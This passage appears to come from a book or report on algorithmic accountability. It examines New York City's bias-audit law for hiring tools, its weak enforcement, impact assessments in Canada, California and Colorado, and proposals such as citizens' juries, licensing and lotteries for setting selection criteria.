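The law dates from 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the duty covers screening as well as final decisions, but not software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply. The vendor has no duty under the law. It can arrange an audit for its customers to rely on, but the employer is responsible if there isn't one.

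The auditor compares results by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects. If the tool only scores people, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", which the city's rules define as the share of the group that scores above the sample median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get the group's impact ratio, the same calculation as in the four-fifths rule.

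Measuring at the median is odd because employers usually choose from the top. Suppose a tool scores 200 men and 200 women, and the employer interviews the 40 highest scorers.

| | Men | Women | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 104 (52%) | 96 (48%) | 0.92 |
| Score in the top 40 | 28 (14%) | 12 (6%) | 0.43 |

The audit would report 0.92, although a man is more than twice as likely as a woman to get an interview.

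The employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, and the rates and ratios. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. This notice is the only part of the law that concerns the criteria, and the employer doesn't have to defend them. DCWP says the law requires no specific action based on an audit's results, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

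### Who decides whether a tool is covered

A tool counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

Suppose an employer combines a software score, a written exam and years of experience, weighted 34%, 33% and 33%. It needs an audit. If it moves one percentage point from the software to the exam, it no longer needs one, although it will hire almost exactly the same people. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and an applicant can't tell whether the employer she is applying to needs an audit.

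The insurer relied on its ranking alone for most applicants, so in New York it should need an audit. But the insurer would be the first to judge whether it needs one, and it might sincerely believe that its recruiter makes the decisions.

*Null Compliance* (2024) studied what employers did with this discretion. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

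The 95% of employers without a posted report did not necessarily all break the law. An employer may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be withholding a bad report. The study calls this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered.

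The students searched only a few months after enforcement began, and mostly looked at employers offering professional jobs. They also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers emailed to applicants. Compliance in 2023 was probably somewhat higher than the students' counts, and it may have changed since.

### Why the published audits look so good

The published reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, but these reports may not represent the tools in use. In a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, produce ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. *Null Compliance* found an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though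 the employer may have stopped using the tool.

Selective publication could easily produce this pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get good results while 40 get bad ones. If all 60 publish but only two of the other 40 do, the public sees 62 reports, 97% of them good.

Employers have a financial reason to behave this way. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If an employer thinks the chance of paying that is 1%, the expected cost is about $5,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 could give applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more, so a lawyer might well advise the employer that breaking the city's law is the cheaper risk.

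### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had mostly waited for complaints. It received only two in the whole period, according to *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), from the local news site Hoodline. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary from a consultancy that sells audit services, reports that operators told one caller to complain to the employer that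 had allegedly broken the law. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Even with a working telephone line, an applicant would have to suspect that an employer had used a covered tool before she could complain that the tool had not been audited.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has ruled on these potential violations. The 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so the department had missed problems among employers that were making some effort. The comparison does not cover the much larger number that had published nothing.

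The department could have consulted its "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper it consulted neither before reaching its conclusions. Six months earlier, its commissioner had told the City Council that the department was struggling because it had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

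### What the city has done since

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to direct complaints to the right place, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. However, Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is unsurprising because it doesn't look for it.

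The department may not have to wait for complaints. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. Either way, staff can read employers' websites without permission, as the students did.

The department has changed a good deal in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is one of those laws, so he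 could enforce it much more actively without further action from the Council.

Part of the definition that lets employers decide whether their tools are covered is in DCWP's own rules, which the department could rewrite. But its *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists planned rule changes up to June 2027, doesn't mention hiring tools.

The New York City Council has done little to change the law itself. *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), introduced in May, would create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP with an online portal for complaints, but it went to committee and had not passed by June. *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's employees and hiring, but puts no new duty on private employers.

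### What a bias audit leaves out

Even with perfect compliance, the audits would be narrow, because the auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool predicts anything or whether what it predicts matters for the job. Choosing applicants by lottery would produce an excellent ratio, and a hospital's requirement for a nursing licence might produce a poor one. At best, the ratio indicates where to investigate further.

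The audit also leaves out age and disability, which are both at issue in the Workday case. Age would be easy to add if employers collected it. Disability is harder, because many applicants prefer not to disclose it, and because a single figure for disabled people could hide the fact that a tool fails only deaf applicants. The graduate's complaint would barely show up in the audit either. The penalty for gaps in CVs might lower the ratio for women, but nobody reading the audit would learn that gaps were the cause.

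The rules on data also let an auditor exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, to avoid drawing conclusions from a handful of people. But because the limit is a percentage instead of a fixed number, an auditor with a sample of 50,000 applicants could leave out a group of 999 people, which is plenty for a reliable comparison. Auditors used this rule to omit 20% of the ratios in the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, mostly those for indigenous groups.

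Applicants who don't state their race or sex also drop out of the comparison. The employer has to report how many there were, but the auditor isn't allowed to estimate the missing information the way lenders do. An audit by race at pymetrics would therefore have left out most applicants.

An employer can rely on data pooled from several employers that use the same tool, provided it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. This kind of pooling hid the gaps in individual positions at pymetrics by averaging them out. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data. The city requires an explanation of where the test data came from but has set no other standards for it.

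### What impact assessments add

An impact assessment can cover what a bias audit leaves out, because the institution has to describe the system's purpose and what could go wrong. But the institution usually writes the assessment itself.

Canada's federal government has the most structured impact assessment. Before a department automates all or part of an administrative decision about people, it must answer about a hundred questions online about such things as the kind of decision, the data, the effects on people's rights and whether those effects are reversible. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels. Level I runs up to 25% of the possible points, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%. Higher levels have stricter requirements for outside review, explanation and human involvement.

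Other questions give points for safeguards. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, the system's risk score falls by 15%. A system that scored 55% would drop from Level III, where a person must make the final decision, to Level II, where the system can make it alone. A department can therefore avoid having a person make the final decision partly by describing its other precautions well. The department publishes its answers, so a journalist or a rejected applicant can at least dispute them. But the requirement covers only the federal government, not private employers, banks or universities.

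California's privacy rules require private companies to write a risk assessment if they use automated technology for important decisions about people, including decisions on jobs, loans and education. The assessment must set out the purpose, the data, the system's logic, the benefits, the possible harms and the safeguards. Vendors must give their customers the facts they need for their own assessments. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess systems already in use. The rules apply only to technology that replaces or largely replaces human decisions, so the insurer might again conclude that they don't apply to it. The privacy statute doesn't cover public and non-profit universities, or much of the financial data that lenders hold.

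An early draft would have prohibited a business from going ahead if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. The final rules make that the goal of the assessment and drop the explicit prohibition. A company therefore weighs its own benefits against the risks to other people, and few managers would conclude that the company should stop.

Colorado's 2024 act came closest to addressing the criteria. It would have required institutions to analyse, every year and after any substantial change, whether their systems posed a risk of discrimination, and to record each system's inputs, outputs, performance measures and known limitations. An institution that followed the act's requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. The legislature dropped these assessments in 2026, before any institution had to write one, so their effect will remain unknown.

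| Document | Who reads it | What that reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| New York City bias audit | The employer; the public sees a summary | Applicants can avoid the employer or complain; the city can fine an employer for a missing audit but not for a bad ratio |
| Canadian questionnaire | The department and the public | The government can refuse approval at the highest level; the public can criticise the answers or cite them in court |
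| California risk assessment | The business; the privacy agency or attorney general on request | Fine a business that has not done a proper assessment |
| Colorado assessment (2024 act, never in force) | The institution; the attorney general on request | Use it as evidence in an enforcement case |

In Bovens's terms, each document records some of the institution's reasons, but the reader who could impose consequences usually sees them only after asking. An agency that knows nothing about a system is unlikely to ask. California tries to solve this by making businesses report each year how many assessments they have done and having an executive sign an attestation. The agency then has a list of companies but still doesn't see their reasons unless it asks.

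### What would make an audit effective

New York City bars auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, helped build the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But the city doesn't approve auditors, and the employer or vendor still chooses and pays them, so a strict auditor may not be hired again.

There is good evidence from pollution audits that an auditor's independence matters. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally hired their own auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories reduced their pollution. A city could assign and pay auditors of hiring algorithms in the same way. Rechecking their work would be harder, because a second auditor can't measure a ranking from outside the way an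 inspector measures smoke. The employer would have to keep the data and the exact version of the model.

An auditor also needs access to the model and its data. A table of results is enough to calculate a ratio, but to find out why the graduate came 212th, the auditor has to rerun the model. To find out whether a fairer model would work as well, the auditor has to train one, as the monitor did at Upstart. *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's model or training data. The law would have to require the vendor to provide them, and Local Law 144 does not cover vendors. To check whether the tool predicts good work, the auditor would also need records of how people performed once hired.

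*Null Compliance* suggests that a better law could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. A minimum would give bad results consequences, but a strict ban on anything below 0.8 would forbid the hospital from requiring a nursing licence while allowing it to hire by lottery. It would also encourage employers to adjust their tools until the ratio reached 0.81, which the Office of Legal Counsel would regard as discrimination itself. It would work better to make an employer with a low ratio justify the criterion to an official, much as it would in a disparate-impact case, but without waiting for an applicant to sue.

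Employers also won't willingly publish evidence against themselves. The city could bar the use of published audits in court, but this would take evidence away from the people the audits are meant to protect. It might be better to make every employer file the full report with the regulator, whatever the results, and publish the summary in a single register. Employers could still lie about whether their tools are covered, so *Null Compliance* also proposes defining a covered tool by what it does. Any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however little weight the employer claims to give it.

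None of this would help much without people to read the reports and ask questions about them, as bank examiners do. DCWP could impose fines from the day the law took effect, but it lacked staff who could tell a good audit from a bad one.

### Do audits mainly lend legitimacy?

Critics object that an audit does more for the employer's reputation than for applicants. An employer can advertise that an independent auditor has tested its tool, and most people will assume the auditor checked whether it works. The published ratio may also make a lawsuit or a stricter law seem unnecessary.

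The critics are mostly right about New York. Employers can withhold bad audits, so a good one gives applicants little information. The law also doesn't require anyone to test the claims that make the tool attractive. But an audit can reasonably lend legitimacy to a party that has earned it. Investors trust a listed company's audited accounts partly because the company can't withhold them after a bad year.

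*Null Compliance* also offers a modest defence of the law. To get an audit, an employer has to find out which tools it uses, collect the results by group and discuss whether it needs the tools. One company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. This could help or hurt applicants there, because the recruiters who replaced the software don't need a bias audit and nobody publishes their impact ratios.

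## Who should decide what counts as a good applicant?

Even if the insurer's ranking passes an audit, predicts well who will stay and is open to a proper appeal, the graduate can still dispute the insurer's right to count caring for a parent against her. Her objection is about legitimacy, and people disagree about who should have to justify a criterion and what would count as a justification.

### The institution's own choice

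Many people would say the insurer may decide for itself, within the law. It pays the trainee's salary, bears the cost if she leaves and knows the work better than a legislator does. If its criterion is foolish, competitors will hire the good people it turns away. Universities claim a similar freedom to choose whom they teach. Legislatures have banned some grounds for refusal, such as race and sex, and anyone who wants another banned can campaign for that.

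This is a good argument for letting employers differ. But it assumes the employer chose its criterion with some knowledge of the work, and that rejected applicants have other employers to turn to. An insurer that left a vendor's default settings on didn't choose its criterion that way, and if its competitors bought the same ranking, they will turn away the same good people.

### Reasons that reasonable people could accept

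Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, starts from a definition of accountability much like Bovens's and asks how to judge the reasons an institution gives. In his example, a bank's software refuses a loan and the customer demands a justification. The bank cites its model's past success or the science behind its test, and the customer doubts both. Accountability becomes a formality that always approves the score if the bank's standards always prevail, but letting the customer's standards always prevail would allow anyone to veto even a careful decision.

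Binns bases his answer on the ideal of public reason, which John Rawls and other political philosophers developed. Under this ideal, people may impose rules on one another only on grounds that every reasonable person could accept. A government may not ban something because a church forbids it, even if the church is right, since citizens can reasonably reject its teaching. A bank would likewise have to defend its score with facts and values that all reasonable people could accept.

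Binns mentions online lenders that observed how quickly applicants scrolled through a website and whether they used capital letters correctly. Suppose people who skip capitals default more often. The lender can prove the correlation, but a borrower might reply that only a cause of default, such as a low income, justifies a refusal. Binns doesn't settle that dispute, but he wants the lender to address it openly by stating what its system is for and what limits it respects. Applicants, like lenders, have to give reasons that others could accept. Someone whom landlords used to favour for his religion can't complain when a new score ignores it, because he has no such reason to offer.

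Binns argues that the law alone can't settle what counts as a good applicant, because legislators can't foresee everything a system will do, and because making an institution justify its system may reveal violations of the law. He also accepts that elected governments may have to meet a stricter standard than companies.

Public reason is more useful for excluding criteria than for choosing between those that remain. The insurer can say that replacing trainees is expensive, and the graduate can say that people shouldn't lose careers for looking after their families. Reasonable people accept both reasons but weigh them differently. A society may also treat its prejudices as beyond dispute. In 1960 many people would have thought it obvious that hiring a married woman was a poor investment.

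### Arbitrary criteria at scale

Some philosophers think that an arbitrary criterion wrongs applicants only when many employers use it. Suppose one employer discards every application written in a particular font. The rule is silly, but an applicant has no right to have an employer pursue profit sensibly, and she can apply elsewhere. If a vendor builds the same rule into software that most employers use, she loses access to most jobs. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary criterion has none. A criterion that predicts performance has some justification, but a company's profit may still be too weak a reason to shut someone out of a whole profession.

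On this view, the remedy is to make employers' decisions differ, even if each employer keeps some odd criteria. But this doesn't help the graduate if only one insurer penalises gaps. Its defenders also have to answer Hedden and Raghavan's objection that a shared ranking doesn't reduce the number of jobs.

### The case against predicting individuals

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticizes "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term covers a college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not one that trains a model on its admissions officers' past decisions, because that model copies their judgement and does not predict an outcome. The paper's argument therefore does not apply to Virginia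 Tech's essay reader, but Upstart's lending model is one of its eight main cases.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found seven recurring flaws. Some are familiar from earlier cases, such as poor targets, unequal errors between groups, gaming, and appeals that use up the time the software saved. They add that life outcomes are hard to predict by any method, and that models are often used on people unlike those in their training data. They also argue that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For instance, a lender that charges a risky borrower more also makes it harder for her to repay, so the prediction helps cause the default.

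Because these flaws come from the way developers build such models, Wang and colleagues expect new systems to share them. They argue that the public accepted these tools on a promise of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that a tool that fails to deliver them has no claim to legitimacy. In the 2023 draft, they therefore called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they wrote instead that their concerns cause it to "fail on its own terms".

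The evidence for such a broad conclusion is uneven. For Upstart, Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of one flaw and only partial or circumstantial evidence of the other six, partly, they say, because developers disclose so little. The alternatives can also be flawed. In the study by Li and colleagues, recruiters reading CVs were worse than a model at predicting whom the company would hire. Wang and colleagues concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Their argument works best as a rule that the developer and the institution must show that a tool does what they claim, instead of critics having to show each time that it doesn't.

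They would also demand more justification from public bodies, for decisions with severe consequences, and wherever people have little choice about who judges them. They demand less in hiring because criteria usually differ from one employer to another. That is less true when many employers buy from the same vendor.

### Criteria that people can read in advance

A legislature or an institution can state its criteria as simple rules before anyone applies. Wang and colleagues give the example of the first Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. Officials gave priority to groups such as healthcare workers and people above a certain age, although they could have used a model to rank everyone by risk of dying. People could see roughly when their turn would come and argue in public about whether a group deserved its place. The rules could also reflect considerations other than risk, such as gratitude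 to hospital staff.

Simple rules are cruder than a model, though perhaps not by much. Wang and colleagues cite research in which well-designed formulas, simple enough to work out by hand, were about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. A bigger danger is that well-organised groups will lobby for rules that favour them, while others, such as unpaid carers, have no lobby as strong.

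Publishing rules also encourages people to game them, which can do harm. A proposed American system for allocating kidneys would have ranked patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting a transplant, so the system would have given people less reason to look after their kidneys. That was one reason the proposal failed.

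### France's Parcoursup

People apply to undergraduate courses in France through a national platform called Parcoursup. The higher-education ministry publishes the code of the central algorithm that works out each day's offers, according to a ministerial answer recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. But that algorithm depends on decisions already made about each course's applicants. A committee at the institution sets its own detailed criteria within a general framework and may use software, known in France as a local algorithm, to apply them.

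A 2018 law let the institutions keep their local criteria and methods largely secret. Only refused applicants could ask how the committee had assessed them, and only after the decision. The students' union UNEF argued that this violated the public's right, under the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, to hold officials to account.

In its *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020*, the Conseil constitutionnel accepted that Parliament could protect the secrecy of admissions committees' deliberations. It noted that no institution may refuse someone on the basis of an algorithm alone, that applicants can read the general criteria and expected skills beforehand, and that a refused applicant can learn how the institution weighted its criteria. But it held that withholding information about the criteria from everyone else after the admissions round had ended went too far. Each institution must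 therefore publish the criteria it used and how far it relied on an algorithm after each round.

An institution can comply with the ruling by describing its criteria in a report, without releasing any code. A decree of February 2021 made these reports compulsory, and a government answer in the records of the Assemblée nationale put their number at more than 11,000 a year. In its press release *Parcoursup* (2020), the union UNEF declared the end of secrecy and read the ruling as an order to publish the algorithms themselves, which goes further than the ruling does.

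The timing is a sensible compromise on gaming, because this year's applicants can't tailor their files to criteria they haven't seen, although next year's can unless the committee changes the criteria. Teachers, journalists and unions can also use the reports to compare courses, which they couldn't do with a private letter to one refused applicant, though most of the 11,000 reports will have few readers. But publication gives nobody the power to reject a bad criterion, and each institution still sets its own.

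### The debate about American cut-offs

McLean (2026) reports in *Should elite colleges share academic cutoffs for admissions?* that the eight Ivy League universities, Stanford, Duke and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology publish no minimum academic requirement for admission. Minimum grades, courses or scores are common at public colleges that admit most applicants.

In April 2026 a Yale University faculty committee delivered its *Report of the Yale Committee on Trust in Higher Education*. According to McLean, the report criticised Yale for leaving "applicants scrambling to second-guess what the university wants". It recommended a published minimum score on the SAT, the standard American admissions test, or an entrance exam of Yale's own (To Vima, *Why Everyone Hates the Ivy League*). The committee also wanted Yale to reduce the preferences it gives some applicants (Insight Into Academia,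 *Yale Report Calls for Sweeping Reforms to Rebuild Public Trust*).

A published minimum would save some people a hopeless application, but it would leave most of the selection unexplained. Suppose 50,000 people apply to a university for 2,000 places, and 10,000 of them fall below the minimum. The university would still refuse 38,000 of the other 40,000, or 95%, on criteria it hasn't published. Even a good minimum could favour families who can pay for tutoring. The university would also still be choosing the standard itself. The committee interviewed students, alumni, politicians and critics, but its members were professors.

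### WeBuildAI: voting with models

In participatory design, the people affected by a system help to build it. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, an American charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, often picking whichever was convenient, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to recommend recipients but was unsure how to weigh need against driving distance.

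Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants over a year, drawn from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. The factors, such as local poverty, distance and the date of the last donation, came from earlier interviews. Each participant chose between possible recipients, two at a time, and a program learned from these choices how much weight to give each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Those who stayed to the end then compared the two models and kept the one that better matched their views.

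For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda voting rule combines the rankings. With m options, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and a last place nothing. Lee and colleagues also asked how much each group's vote should count. All but one participant wanted unequal votes, and on average they gave staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

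In an invented example with three possible recipients, A, B and C, a first place is worth two points and a second place one.

| Group | Votes | Honest ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | B, C, A |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, A, C |
| Donors | 11 | B, A, C |

B wins with 154 points, against 122 for A and 24 for C. But if the staff pretend to like B least and rank the options A, C, B, then B drops to 108 points and A wins with 122. This would fail if each group had equal votes. The vote weights are therefore value choices too, and a large group can exploit them. Lee and colleagues think such manipulation is unlikely in their system because no individual directly controls the result. Participants also submit a general model instead of voting on each donation.

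They tested the combined model on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least would have got about 20% of the donations, compared with 5% under the staff's decisions. More food would have gone to poorer areas, and the median trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. The test was a simulation, so it can't show how volunteers or recipients would have reacted.

Participants also learned about one another. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short trips, but many gave similar weight to need. The method of asking also affected people's answers. One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules but short trips when she compared individual cases, and she kept the model based on the comparisons.

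The people who ate the food took no part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers relied on recipient organisations to represent their interests. All but one of the participants were white. Participation can therefore leave out the people with the most at stake, and a majority of those who do take part may choose a criterion that is unfair to the rest. Lee and colleagues suggest using public reason to limit what participants may choose.

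They also suggest that the method could help design hiring tools. But the charity's participants broadly agreed on whom to help, whereas job applicants are rivals, and each has a reason to build a model that favours people like herself. The method also used only eight to ten factors, which a person can think about one by one, while a hiring model may use hundreds.

*Voices in the Loop* (2026) found that records of participatory AI projects are uneven, so it is hard to judge how often the projects succeed. *The Right to AI* (2025) adds that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing, and that such projects are hard to extend to a whole country.

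### Citizens' juries

A citizens' jury avoids some of the problems with volunteers. Organisers choose a small group, partly at random, so that it resembles the population. The jurors hear from experts and advocates for several days, discuss a question and make a recommendation. Data & Society (2023) argues for involving the public because data scientists often lack the context to understand how their design choices affect people.

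In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office helped commission two juries in England on whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made them less accurate. Each jury had 18 members and sat for five days. The jurors considered four uses of AI. They preferred accuracy for the two medical uses, but for the other two, including screening job applications, they valued explanations at least as much. So informed members of the public can distinguish between fields, and a vendor shouldn't assume that people want the most accurate hiring tool if its decisions are harder to explain.

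Random selection makes it hard for organised groups to pack a jury, but these groups can still try to influence which witnesses the jury hears and how the organisers word the question. Small juries can also miss minorities. A purely random jury of 18 has about a 40% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population, so organisers often reserve places. Jurors are better suited to answering broad questions, such as whether employers should penalise time spent caring for relatives, than to setting hundreds of weights. Experts could then explain the trade-offs of each answer. A jury's advice is usually not binding, so an institution can commission a jury and ignore what it recommends.

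### A licence before use

Under a licensing system, a vendor would have to satisfy a regulator before anyone could use its tool. Wang and colleagues propose something close to this. They wrote 27 questions about the seven flaws, and think that developers who can't answer them satisfactorily should not go ahead. The EU's AI Act will require a check before sale, but hiring and credit vendors will generally check their own tools.

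California's rules for car insurance come closer to a real licence. Voters chose the main criteria in 1988 when they passed Proposition 103, which requires driving record, annual mileage and years of driving experience to count most, in that order. Insurers also need the state's approval before they change their rates, and a regulator with its own specialists checks their calculations. Insurers complain that approval takes too long.

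Delay would be a greater problem for software that vendors update every few weeks. A regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. Licensing also costs money, which large vendors can afford more easily than small ones. If it drove small vendors out of the market, more employers would rely on the same ranking, which would make monoculture worse. A regulator that depends on vendors for its expertise may also come to adopt their views.

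How much freedom institutions keep depends on what the licence covers. A regulator could require proof that a tool predicts what its vendor claims, and let each employer choose what to predict. Or it could reject a target, such as an applicant's likelihood of asking for sick leave, however accurate the predictions. Checking predictions takes mostly technical skill, but rejecting targets requires a public mandate, because the regulator would be deciding what employers may select for.

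### Lotteries among the qualified

In a partial lottery, an institution sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among the people who meet it. Wang and colleagues suggest this for scarce opportunities, including college places and research grants, when nobody can reliably predict who will do best.

Suppose 100 of the insurer's 400 applicants meet its standard, and it has 20 interviews to offer. If it chooses by lottery, each of the 100 has a 20% chance. Someone who enters ten such lotteries has an 89% chance of at least one interview. If ten insurers instead shared one ranking of the same people and each interviewed the top 20, the person ranked 60th would never get an interview.

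With a lottery, the insurer may interview fewer good applicants. If half of its 20 highest-ranked applicants would do well as trainees, but only 40 of the 100 qualified applicants would, the expected number of good interviewees would fall from ten to eight. If the ranking can hardly distinguish between qualified applicants, the loss is close to zero. An employer could also keep several equally accurate models and pick one at random for each applicant, so that one model's mistake about her would not count against her everywhere she applies.

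A lottery gives people little reason to polish an application beyond the minimum, although it makes reaching the minimum more valuable. Whoever sets that minimum still chooses a criterion, so the graduate would gain nothing if the insurer required a CV without gaps. Many people also dislike leaving important decisions to chance. Under APB, the French system that preceded Parcoursup, some oversubscribed courses drew lots. According to an entry in the records of the Assemblée nationale, nearly 170 programmes allocated places this way, which the writer considered unequal and unjust, and the change to Parcoursup ended the practice. Dutch medical schools, by contrast, used a lottery for decades from the 1970s, giving better odds to applicants with better school grades.

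### Universities, employers and lenders

Public universities have the least claim to choose their criteria privately. They spend public money, and citizens are entitled to question public administration, which was the basis of the French ruling. Because they fill similar places every year, they can publish general criteria before people apply and a detailed report afterwards. A citizens' jury could advise on priorities such as local applicants or family circumstances, and academics could judge what a course demands. If Ofqual had put its model to a jury, it might have learned before results day that people would not accept limiting a pupil's grade by the results of earlier pupils. Where qualified applicants are nearly equal, universities would be more honest to use a lottery than to separate them by a fraction of a point. Private universities can claim more freedom, but those that receive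 public money should at least publish their criteria.

A legislature can't sensibly write criteria for every job, and an employer can't convene a jury to fill one vacancy. It makes more sense for the law to ban particular criteria and make vendors prove their claims, because one vendor's choices affect so many applicants. German law also requires an employer with a works council, which staff elect to represent them, to get its consent for general hiring guidelines, including those that rely on AI. This gives a say to people who know the work, but the council represents existing employees, who may care little whether applicants are rejected for gaps in their CVs.

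Lotteries suit lenders badly because a bank can lend to everyone above its cut-off, so a lottery would only turn away good borrowers at random. Giving borrowers votes on the score wouldn't work well either, because other people would bear the losses on bad loans. Lenders mostly agree on what they want to predict, and the disputed value choice is how much profit they should give up for a fairer model. Upstart, its monitor and both advocacy groups wanted a regulator to decide that. A regulator could publish a proposed limit, such as 2% of expected profit, ask lenders what it would cost them and borrowers what they would gain, and then defend its decision to elected politicians. In the United States, this would probably have to be a state regulator, because the CFPB no longer accepts that the credit statute covers disparate impact.
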